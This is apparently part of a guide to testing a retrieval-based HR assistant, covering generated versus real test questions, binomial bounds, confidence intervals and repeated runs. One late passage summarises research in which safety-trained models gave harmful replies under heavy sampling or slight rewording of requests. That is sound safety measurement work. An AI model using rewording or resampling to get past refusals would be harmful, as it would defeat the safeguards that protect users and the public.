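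Two studies from 2026 found that generated questions could mislead a team about the retriever as well. In the Warsaw study, the best retriever on generated questions combined keywords with embeddings. It placed the right source in its top five for 90% of them, compared with 85% for embeddings alone in the same database. On student questions, the hybrid scored 52.7% and embeddings alone scored 54.5%. That difference is only three questions out of 165, though Kucia and Gawlik describe it as a reversed ranking. The study does show that the hybrid lost its advantage on student questions and was still slower, taking 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. A program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%.

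*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used 1,000 real queries to the Danish National Encyclopedia and three generated sets of the same size to study when HyDE is worth using. HyDE is a slow technique in which a language model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches with that. On generated keyword queries, the share for which the system found any documents was 32.9 percentage points higher with HyDE than with a hybrid search. On real queries, the gain was 14.2 points.

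The difference is starker in their headline comparison, where over 90% of generated queries appeared to need a language model's help with the search, but only 27.8% of real ones did. The two figures seem to use different rules. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing, and by that rule the figure for the generated keyword queries would be nearly 40%. That smaller difference could still lead a team to pay for a technique it often doesn't need.

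The direction of the error is hard to predict. Generated questions made every retriever in Warsaw look better than it was, but made the encyclopedia's hybrid search look worse. In both cases, the misleading comparison involved a technique whose value depends on how people word their questions. The rankings were more reliable when the number of chunks or the embedding model changed. The HR team can probably rely on generated questions to show that five chunks are much better than one, but should wait for real questions before deciding on keyword search, query rewriting or the language model.

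### Using generated questions and rechecking them

Generated questions help find failures and fill gaps. Suppose the HR team suspects that the assistant mishandles questions about changing country during sick leave. Real traffic might supply one such question a month, but a model can write 50 variations in a minute. If the assistant fails ten of them, the engineers have a problem to fix, even if the wording is not typical. Husain and Shankar warn that models miss the quirks of specialised documents and misrepresent some groups of users, so the policy lead should read every generated question.

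As with any diagnostic set, the ten failures can't be used to estimate how many employees get a bad answer. Weighting each kind of question by how often employees ask it won't necessarily fix this. In Warsaw, retrieval scores were 29 to 37 percentage points lower on student questions than on generated ones, and the difference remained statistically significant after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic. The students' wording and choice of pages within each topic probably contributed to the difference too.

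Once the pilot begins, the team can compare its generated questions with real ones. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch and comparing the two sets by topic, length, source and the share answerable from the documents. This comparison doesn't require reference answers. The following example for the HR assistant uses invented figures.

| | 60 generated questions | 200 pilot questions | What the team does |
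|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 17 words | 7 words | Rewrites the generated questions, using pilot questions as examples |
| About payslips | 5% | 31% | Reads more payslip answers from the pilot |
| Needs a country but gives none | 10% | 28% | Generates more questions with missing details |
| No policy covers it | 15% | 6% | Keeps them, because an invented policy could do serious harm |

If the team has tried several prompts for generating questions, it can also check which one produces the most realistic set. *SynQuE* (2025) offers ways to score generated datasets against unlabelled real examples. The scores are meant for choosing training data, so the highest-scoring set may not be the best test set.

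The team should then run at least two versions of the assistant on both sets of questions and compare the size and direction of the improvement. If a new retriever gains eight points on generated questions and nothing on pilot questions, it has probably improved on wording that employees don't use. This comparison requires records for the pilot questions, so the policy lead should start with a random selection of them. Each record's "Origin" field should state whether an employee or a model wrote the question, so the team can report the two results separately.

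## What zero or one bad answer in a test shows

With a failure rate of 1%, the tester who tried 50 questions before launch had about a 60% chance of seeing no bad answers. A perfect score therefore rules out only failure rates so high that 50 questions would almost certainly have produced a bad answer.

The binomial model gives the chance of seeing zero or one bad answer in n trials at a given rate p. It treats each trial as an independent draw with the same chance p of a bad answer. Each answer is good with chance 1 − p, so the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of exactly one bad answer is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), because the bad answer can come in any of n places.

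If 100 teams each ran 100 trials on an assistant with a 1% failure rate, about 37 would see no bad answers, 37 would see one, 18 would see two, and eight would see three or more. So a team that sees no bad answers and a team that sees one could easily have equally good assistants.

### The rule of three

By convention, a test with no bad answers rules out any failure rate that would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no bad answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for the tester's 50 trials.

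A shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when the failure rate p is small, so for n trials n × p must be about 3. A clean test therefore rules out failure rates that would have produced more than about three bad answers on average. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

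| Clean trials | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1% | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Bad answers a month at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 5.8% | 6% | 5,800 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 2.95% | 3% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.99% | 1% | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.30% | 0.3% | 300 |

A test with no bad answers needs at least 299 trials to put the bound below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure for tests of harmful output from AI models. At five minutes an answer, the HR policy lead would need about 25 hours to grade them. A lower limit takes proportionally more trials. To show that fewer than 0.2% of answers are severely bad, the team needs about 1,500 trials without a severe failure. For a limit of 0.1%, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting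 AI-written text, gives a minimum of 2,995.

Even an assistant that comfortably meets the target will often give at least one bad answer in a test of 299 trials. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, this will happen 78% of the time.

With one bad answer, the team needs 473 trials to put the bound below 1%. But it has to choose the size of the test beforehand, because the formulas above don't apply to a test that stops when the results look good. Suppose the team plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then adds 174 more, hoping for no further failures. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

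*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that has a language model translate plain English into SysML v2, a language for describing engineered products, and returns any errors from an automatic checker to the model for another attempt. All 604 test cases eventually passed the checker, compared with 309 on the first attempt. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, but limits this claim to cases like those in the test, drawn from the same mix of four language models. A failure means only that the checker rejected the final version.

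### What 95% confidence means

As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests. A bound of 1% therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%.

The probability that a particular assistant is good enough also depends on how common good assistants are. For example, suppose a company tests 100 assistants with 299 trials each, and 90 of them give bad answers 1.1% of the time while the other ten do so 0.1% of the time. About three of the worse assistants and seven of the better ones will give no bad answers in the test. All ten will have a 95% upper bound just below 1%, but the true rate for three of them is above 1%.

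Kaur measures the strength of a result by comparing how likely it would be under two particular failure rates, such as 0.5% and 1%. In a test of 100 trials, getting no bad answers is 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate, and getting exactly one is 1.2 times as likely at the higher rate, so neither result helps much in telling the two rates apart. A test with no bad answers needs 458 trials before that result is ten times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

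In a larger test, a single bad answer can even be evidence that the failure rate is low. An assistant with a 1% failure rate should give about five bad answers in 520 trials, and getting only one is almost seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But 520 trials do little to distinguish between much lower rates. A test with no bad answers is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

### Four intervals for one bad answer in 100

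The bounds so far have been one-sided. They limit only how high the failure rate could be, with a 5% chance of error. A two-sided 95% interval gives both a lower and an upper limit and usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is higher. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval for the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit of its 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 100 trials with no failures, that is 3.6%, compared with the one-sided 2.95%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 368 such trials instead of 299.

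A one-sided bound suits a team checking whether the failure rate is below a limit, and a two-sided interval suits a team estimating the rate. Reports should state which they use, since "95%" can describe either. Eypasch and colleagues, for instance, call 3/n the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, although it is the one-sided bound.

Now suppose the HR team runs 100 trials and gets one bad answer. It can choose from several two-sided intervals.

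Most textbooks give the normal interval, also called the Wald interval. It assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the width of that curve from the observed rate. With q for the observed rate, the interval is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). For one failure in 100, it runs from about −1% to 3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. It does worse with no failures, because the term under the square root is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the team had proved that the assistant never fails.

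The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve but calculates the width separately for each candidate true rate. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed and true rates) would be 2.2 percentage points. The observed 1% would then be 1.8 standard errors away, within the permitted 1.96, so the interval includes 5%. If the true rate were 6%, the observed rate would be 2.1 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 6%. The full interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Its limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation, so they can be calculated without testing each candidate.

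The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit, 5.4%, is the bad-answer rate at which a test would produce at most one bad answer 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit, 0.03%, is the rate at which a test would produce at least one bad answer 2.5% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed about the failure rate before the test. The test results update the prior to a new distribution, the posterior, and the interval covers the posterior's middle 95%. A common prior is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* bad answers and *b* good ones. After *x* bad answers in *n* trials, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. One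 bad answer in 100 trials updates it to Beta(2, 100), whose middle 95% runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

| Method | No bad answers in 100 | One bad answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
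| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 2.5% | 0.1% to 4.6% |

(By convention, the Jeffreys interval starts at 0% when there are no failures.)

All the methods except the normal interval give fairly similar ranges for one failure in 100. The rate could be well under 1% or as high as about 5%, which for the HR assistant means between a few hundred and about 5,000 bad answers a month.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

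Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They then measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

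With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the test's results, also did worse in smaller tests. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to 95%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and point out that they take only a few lines of code.

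The simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat because it draws the true rates uniformly, which matches the method's uniform prior exactly and guarantees the right coverage on average. With other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the tests grew.

More importantly for the HR team, the study barely covers rare failures. Only about one in 50 of the randomly drawn systems would fail less than 2% of the time, and the extra checks at fixed rates went no lower than a 5% failure rate. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of 100-trial tests have no bad answers and give a normal interval of zero width, so the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, far less than 92.5%.

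A larger test does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the normal interval's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592, because the interval from a test with one failure just includes 0.5% at 591 trials but not at 592. Since 15% of tests of this size have exactly one failure, the extra trial lowers coverage by 15 points.

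The Wilson interval is also less reliable at some very low failure rates. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is roughly 0.18 divided by the number of trials. For a test of 100, that is just under 0.18%, close to the 0.2% rate of severe failures in the HR example. At that rate, a single failure puts the lower limit above the true rate. This error makes the assistant look worse than it is, so it is unlikely to mislead a team into releasing it.

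An upper limit that is too low is more dangerous, and the one-sided Wilson method gives one when there are no failures. It puts the limit below 1% after 268 clean trials, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 6.8% chance of passing that test, more than the 5% the method is supposed to allow. Brown and colleagues and *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) both warn that one-sided intervals are sensitive to skew, and the results of rare-failure tests are very skewed.

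The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the stated level, which is useful for a claim such as "fewer than 1% of answers are bad", though Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative". With no failures, its one-sided version gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule of three approximates. The Wilson interval is a good choice for describing ordinary test results, where an interval that is slightly too wide or too narrow does little harm.

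### When a prior helps and when it decides the answer

Different reasonable priors lead to nearly the same answer when a test has plenty of failures, but the choice of prior matters much more when it has none. After 100 trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 2.9%, while the Jeffreys prior gives the same chance that it is below 1.9%. The results differ this much even though statisticians often call both priors noninformative, meaning that they are supposed to add almost nothing to the data.

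Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such priors are also unrealistic. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their weight on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would expect of an HR assistant after its first week of development. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what people actually know.

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that helps organs show up on X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk, although nothing suggested that the new agent was more dangerous. They chose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the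 167 patients, the average fell to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%.

The HR team could do something similar if it had tested an earlier version of the assistant. Suppose it chooses a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has an average of 1% and counts for about as much as 100 trials. After 100 clean trials of the new version, the average falls to 0.5%, and there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1.5%. Using the earlier results this way makes sense if the new version resembles the old one.

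A strong prior can make the test almost irrelevant. With Beta(10, 990), which carries as much weight as 1,000 trials, the same clean test lowers the average failure rate only from 1% to 0.91%. A team that starts from Beta(1, 299) can report a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1% without running a single trial. A team that uses a prior should say where it came from and how a different prior would change the conclusion. For a release decision, the earlier results behind the prior also need to come from a similar system, because a new language model or retriever may fail in ways that the old one did not.

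Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-alarm rate. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases, and the chance that she had the disorder was just under 2%. With the average from a Bayesian analysis, about 0.007%, the chance was 5.3%. Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate therefore made the disorder seem less likely. The HR team would similarly underestimate the chance that a flagged answer was bad if it used an upper bound on an LLM judge's false-alarm rate.

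### Measuring a 1% rate to within a fifth

Three hundred clean trials locate the failure rate to within one percentage point, but they are almost useless for estimating it in relative terms. Rates of 0.9% and 0.01% are both below 1%, yet at 100,000 answers a month, the first means 900 bad answers and the second means ten. The blog post *First time seeing a rare event* points out that if no failures have occurred, the estimate is zero, which is infinitely too small in proportion if the true rate is anything above zero.

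McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that teams should plan tests of rare events around relative precision. They show that if a team expects a 1% failure rate and wants a margin of four percentage points either way, the standard formula gives a sample size of 24 trials. Most tests of that size contain no failures, and the 95% normal interval contains the true rate only 21% of the time.

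The number of trials needed to measure a rate p to within a relative margin r is n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p). Measuring a 1% rate to within a fifth of its value, between 0.8% and 1.2%, takes about 9,500 trials (p = 0.01, r = 0.2). Measuring a 50% rate to within a fifth, between 40% and 60%, takes only 96.

| Precision wanted for a 1% failure rate | Interval | Trials | Hours to grade at five minutes each |
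|---|---|---|---|
| Within a half | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1,500 | 125 |
| Within a fifth | 0.8% to 1.2% | 9,500 | 790 |
| Within a tenth | 0.9% to 1.1% | 38,000 | 3,170 |

These sizes depend on how many failures a test is expected to produce. When failures are rare, their count typically varies by about its square root and usually stays within twice that. A test that should produce 95 bad answers will usually produce between about 76 and 114, or within a fifth of the expected number. A team needs roughly 95 failures for this precision, however rare they are, so measuring the 0.2% rate of severe failures equally well would take about 48,000 trials.

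The formula requires a guess at the rate before the test begins. If the team plans for 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, it will see about half as many failures as it expected, and the margin will be about 28% instead of 20%. McGrath and Burke suggest using experience of similar systems to find at least the right order of magnitude. The HR team could get this first guess from a pilot.

They also found that the choice of interval matters less in a test large enough to measure the rate. For a 1% failure rate, they looked for the smallest test in which a 95% interval had a coverage between 94% and 96% and an average margin of no more than half the rate. The normal interval first met both limits at 1,600 trials and the Clopper-Pearson interval at 2,000. The Wilson interval was the first to stay within the limits as the test grew, from about 2,600 trials, compared with 8,000 for the normal interval.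 The methods disagree most in small tests, which can't measure a rare failure well with any method. But small tests are the ones most teams have the resources to run, so the HR team still has to choose its interval with care.

A team may only need to know whether the rate of bad answers is below 1%, not what the rate is to within a fifth. If the true rate is far lower, a few hundred trials may be enough.

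### Three assumptions

All these calculations assume the questions come from real use. If the team runs 299 trials on a random sample of helpdesk tickets and finds no bad answers, the 1% bound applies to helpdesk questions, but not necessarily to the questions users ask the assistant. Finding no bad answers on the diagnostic set gives no bound for either.

The calculations also assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If a grader catches only half of the bad answers and finds none in 299 trials, the test shows that the grader would flag fewer than 1% of answers as bad. The true rate of bad answers could therefore be almost 2%.

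Finally, the upper bounds assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the team asks 100 questions three times each and finds no bad answers. If the assistant always gives the same answer to a repeated question, the team has only 100 independent results, not 300, and the upper bound is 2.95% instead of 0.99%. Fifty versions of one question written from the same template can cause the same problem, since a flaw in one passage may affect all of them.

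## Testing whether failures are spread out or concentrated

An assistant with a 1% failure rate might fail each question once in a hundred runs, or it might fail the same 1% of questions on every run. Real systems are between these extremes, and where they are in that range determines how much a team learns from repeating its test questions.

Suppose the HR team tests an assistant of each kind on 100 randomly drawn questions, running each question ten times. The assistant with spread-out failures has 1,000 separate chances to fail, so its chance of giving no bad answers is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000. The assistant with concentrated failures has only 100 chances, because a question that passes once will pass all ten times. Its chance of giving no bad answers is 37%, the same as if the team had run each question once.

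Both assistants give 1,000 bad answers a month, but the failures would affect employees differently. If failures are spread out, an employee who doubts an answer can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one. If they are concentrated, asking again produces the same mistake, and the repetition makes the mistake look more credible. The mistakes may also keep affecting the same people, such as every warehouse supervisor who asks about sick pay.

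Concentrated failures are easier to repair. They usually have a cause that engineers can find, such as last year's parental-leave policy still being in the corpus, and one correction can prevent hundreds of bad answers a month. Spread-out failures have no single cause to remove, but voting can reduce them. If the assistant drafts three answers and sends one that at least two drafts agree on, it sends a bad answer only when at least two drafts are bad, which cuts the rate from 1% to about 0.03%. Voting doesn't help with a question that fails every time. It also triples the running cost, and the system needs a way to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

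### A failure probability for each question

To describe the cases in between, give each question its own failure probability, p. The failure rate, μ, is the average of p over all questions. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how concentrated the failures are:

r = (variance of p between questions) / (μ × (1 − μ))

The value of r is 0 if every question has the same failure probability and 1 if every question either always fails or never does. When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a question that failed on one run will fail on the next. For example, if 2% of questions fail half the time and the others never fail, the failure rate is 1% and r is about 0.5.

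When r is above zero, repeating a question gives less information about the failure rate than asking a new one. With k runs per question, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (k − 1)r times the variance from the same number of independent trials. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. With ten runs per question and an r of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 trials give about as precise an estimate as 180 independent ones. Running the same 100 questions more often would hardly help, because n questions can never give a more precise estimate than n / r independent trials, which is 200 here.

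| r | Design effect for ten runs | Value of 100 questions run ten times, in independent trials | Value with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 129 | 133 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Measured values of r tend to be high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The median correlation was 0.74, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) did 64 runs of each of 50 questions that require facts from several documents, and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 for eight model set-ups. GPT-5 with web search had the lowest correlation and the highest accuracy.

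Failures were common in both studies, so the figures are only a rough guide to an assistant that fails 1% of the time. As a team fixes the assistant's answers to questions it always gets wrong, the remaining failures may well be more spread out.

The HR team cannot estimate r from a test with no bad answers. In that case, it should apply the rule of three to the number of questions, not the number of trials. The resulting bound is safe for any pattern of failures, because repeating a question can only make a failure more likely to show up.

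### Standard errors clustered by question

Suppose the 1,000 trials contain ten bad answers. The estimated rate is 1%, and the usual formula for independent trials gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. But the ten bad answers could have come from ten different questions or all from one.

A clustered standard error accounts for this. If every question has the same number of runs, the team calculates each question's share of bad answers, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of questions. The result is 0.30 points when ten questions fail once each, but 1.0 point, about three times the usual figure, when one question fails ten times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests with related questions, such as several about one passage. If 20 of the HR team's questions depend on the same paragraph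 of the absence policy, they belong in one cluster.

Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with web search in 3,200 trials on 50 questions, and it was right in 77.3% of them. If the trials had been independent, the 95% interval would run from 75.9% to 78.8%. The interval they report allows for there being only 50 questions and is much wider, from 68.9% to 85.8%.

Clustered normal intervals are still unreliable in a small test. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that they missed the true rate too often when there were few clusters. In the example with one failing question, the interval would run from −1% to 3%, just as it does for one bad answer in 100 single runs. A simple alternative is to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from only the first run of each question. This discards information, but the interval's guarantee then holds.

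### When to add questions and when to repeat them

Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of the estimated rate into two parts. With n questions and k runs of each, the formula is:

variance = (variance between questions) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × k)

If the team can run 1,000 trials in total, n × k is fixed and so is the second part. Only the first part depends on how the team divides its trials, and it is smallest when every trial uses a new question. With an r of 0.5, running 100 questions ten times each gives an estimate with more than five times the variance of running 1,000 questions once each.

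That assumes new questions cost nothing to write. Zhou and colleagues worked out the best number of runs when they do have a cost. In terms of r, it is:

√( (1 − r) / r × (cost of a new question) / (cost of one more run) )

The HR policy lead needs about 15 minutes to write a question with its evidence and five minutes to grade an answer. At that ratio, the best number of runs per question is 1.7 if r is 0.5, and one if r is 0.74, the programming study's median. If an LLM judge did the grading and each extra run were equivalent to six seconds of the policy lead's time, the best number at an r of 0.5 would be about 12. The gain would be modest, though, since Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%.

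Repeated runs are more valuable when a team compares two versions of a system on the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both versions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variation between runs was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. Averaging over several runs reduces the variation between runs.

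A team may care only about a fixed list of questions, such as the 50 that employees ask most often. It doesn't need to generalise to other questions, so the variation between questions doesn't matter and each repeat makes the estimate more precise. Treating all the runs as independent then makes the interval too wide. In the programming study, the interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

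### The chance that every run succeeds

If ten shift workers ask the same question about sick pay, the company would like all ten to get a good answer. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a question succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, and Anthropic's engineers recommend it for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time. (A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.)

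A question that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^10 of 0.99 to the power 10, or 90.4%. For a whole test set, the team has to compute (1 − p)^k for each question, where p is that question's failure probability, and average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives a lower figure unless every question has the same failure probability.

| Pattern, all with a failure rate of 1% | pass^10 |
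|---|---|
| Every question fails 1% of the time | 90.4% |
| 2% of questions fail half the time | 98.0% |
| 1% of questions fail every time | 99.0% |

A high pass^10 is therefore not always good for employees. The last row has the highest score because the assistant consistently gets the same questions wrong.

The gap can be very large when failures are common. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran 739 questions about software products ten times each through a RAG system already in use. The system retrieved the right documentation page in 61.5% of runs. It did so in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions and in none for 30.6%. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance, fewer than 1% would have succeeded in all ten runs, and nearly all would have succeeded at least once. The observed figures imply an r of at least about 0.79, which puts this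 system much closer to the concentrated extreme.

Gupta and colleagues measured whether the system found one particular page, not whether its answer was right. Some of the questions that "never" succeeded may have been answered well from another page, which would make the failures look more concentrated than they were.

### Harmful requests and arithmetic problems

Two studies of language models without retrieval seem to conflict. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models that their developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, sampled with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.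 For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

This shows that many requests can fail, but not that they fail equally often. A request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that produced 5,000. Grading errors could also explain part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once even if all their answers were safe. The judge's error rate on Olmo's safe answers must have been lower than that, since it flagged fewer than a fifth of the requests.

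Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that failures were strongly concentrated. They took templates for school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In one template, about a juggler's golf balls, roughly 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. The model would set up the calculation correctly and then get 84 × 2/7 wrong. A single input value also accounted for 86% of another model's failures on one template and 81% of a third model's failures on a different template.

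These are the most striking cases, and failures on some other templates were much more evenly spread. The method also made failures look more concentrated, because Kim and colleagues ran each problem many times and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong, which removes most occasional errors. They found that failures became more concentrated as the number of votes increased, and warn that a single run per problem would give a less regular pattern.

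The two results are compatible because a system can have a small chance of failing on many questions while a few questions account for most of its failures. Sampling 10,000 answers reveals the rare failures, and majority voting removes them.

Neither study involved a RAG system, and the models were mostly small. But a RAG system has other reasons to fail repeatedly on the same question. If a policy is missing from the corpus, no run can retrieve it. Most of the errors that Leung and colleagues studied began before the generation stage. The search doesn't have to add randomness, since *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that standard methods for searching embeddings can return identical results on every run. The failures of an HR assistant with a fixed search procedure would therefore probably be more concentrated than those of a language model on its own.

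### RAG systems across repeats and rewordings

That expectation is weaker for systems in which the language model plans the searches, as it did in the software-documentation study. An LLM judge compared every pair of answers to the same question and rated about a quarter of the pairs as not equivalent. Gupta and colleagues traced each of these pairs back to the step where the two runs first differed. In 44% of them, that step was the search, most often because the model had sent a different number of queries at the start. In 18%, the runs had followed the same steps and only the final text differed. That group included 185 pairs in which the two answers contradicted each other. In one pair, one answer said that users cannot reset a "production sandbox", and the other said that they can, with caution.

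Fixing the number of searches might make such a system's answers more consistent, including its wrong ones, though Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

Employees rarely phrase a request the same way, so the team also needs to know how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of explaining how to spread xenophobia rose from about one in eight million to 28% when "best way" became "leading method" and a few other words changed. This was the worst of that request's 25 rewordings, and the starting probability was estimated indirectly rather than counted.

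RAG systems are also sensitive to wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on paraphrases of questions from six public sets. The researchers switched off random sampling, so any difference between answers came from the wording. Two paraphrases of a question typically had only two or three of their five retrieved documents in common. According to an LLM judge, the answers agreed 48% to 78% of the time, depending on the question set. When the model received the same documents for every paraphrase, agreement rose to between 68% and 89%, so both retrieval and generation contributed to the disagreement. Some questions had several good answers, so answers that disagree aren't necessarily wrong.

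*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy, in systems where the model decides whether to search. People rewrote each of 600 questions in two ways, and at least one rewrite changed one model's decision in up to 55% of cases, depending on the question set. Spelling errors lowered one system's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. The errors were severe, turning "the child of the director" into "ght childer ar the directer", so ordinary typing mistakes would presumably do less damage.

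The HR assistant's probability of failure therefore depends on a question's wording as well as its topic. It might always fail the sick-on-holiday question in one employee's words and never in another's. If the team repeats only the exact wording in its record, it may think a failure is more concentrated than it is, or miss it altogether. When the team runs a question several times, it should usually reword it each time but still treat all the rewordings as one cluster.

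### Rerunning the failures

The HR team can estimate how concentrated its failures are by repeating only the questions that failed. Suppose it runs 1,000 randomly drawn pilot questions once each and gets ten bad answers. It then runs each of those ten questions ten more times, with the same wording. If 60 of the 100 new answers are bad, r is about 0.6. The estimate is rough because it rests on ten questions, but repeating all 1,000 questions ten times would have taken 10,000 more runs.

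The team can also write and run ten rewordings of each failed question, keeping the correct answer the same. Together, the results suggest where to look for the cause.

| Bad answers in ten identical reruns | Bad answers in ten rewordings | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | A missing, outdated or contradictory policy | Correct the corpus |
| 10 | 2 | A search that misses the passage for some wordings | Improve retrieval or query rewriting |
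| 5 | 5 | Searches that the model plans differently each time | Fix the number of searches |
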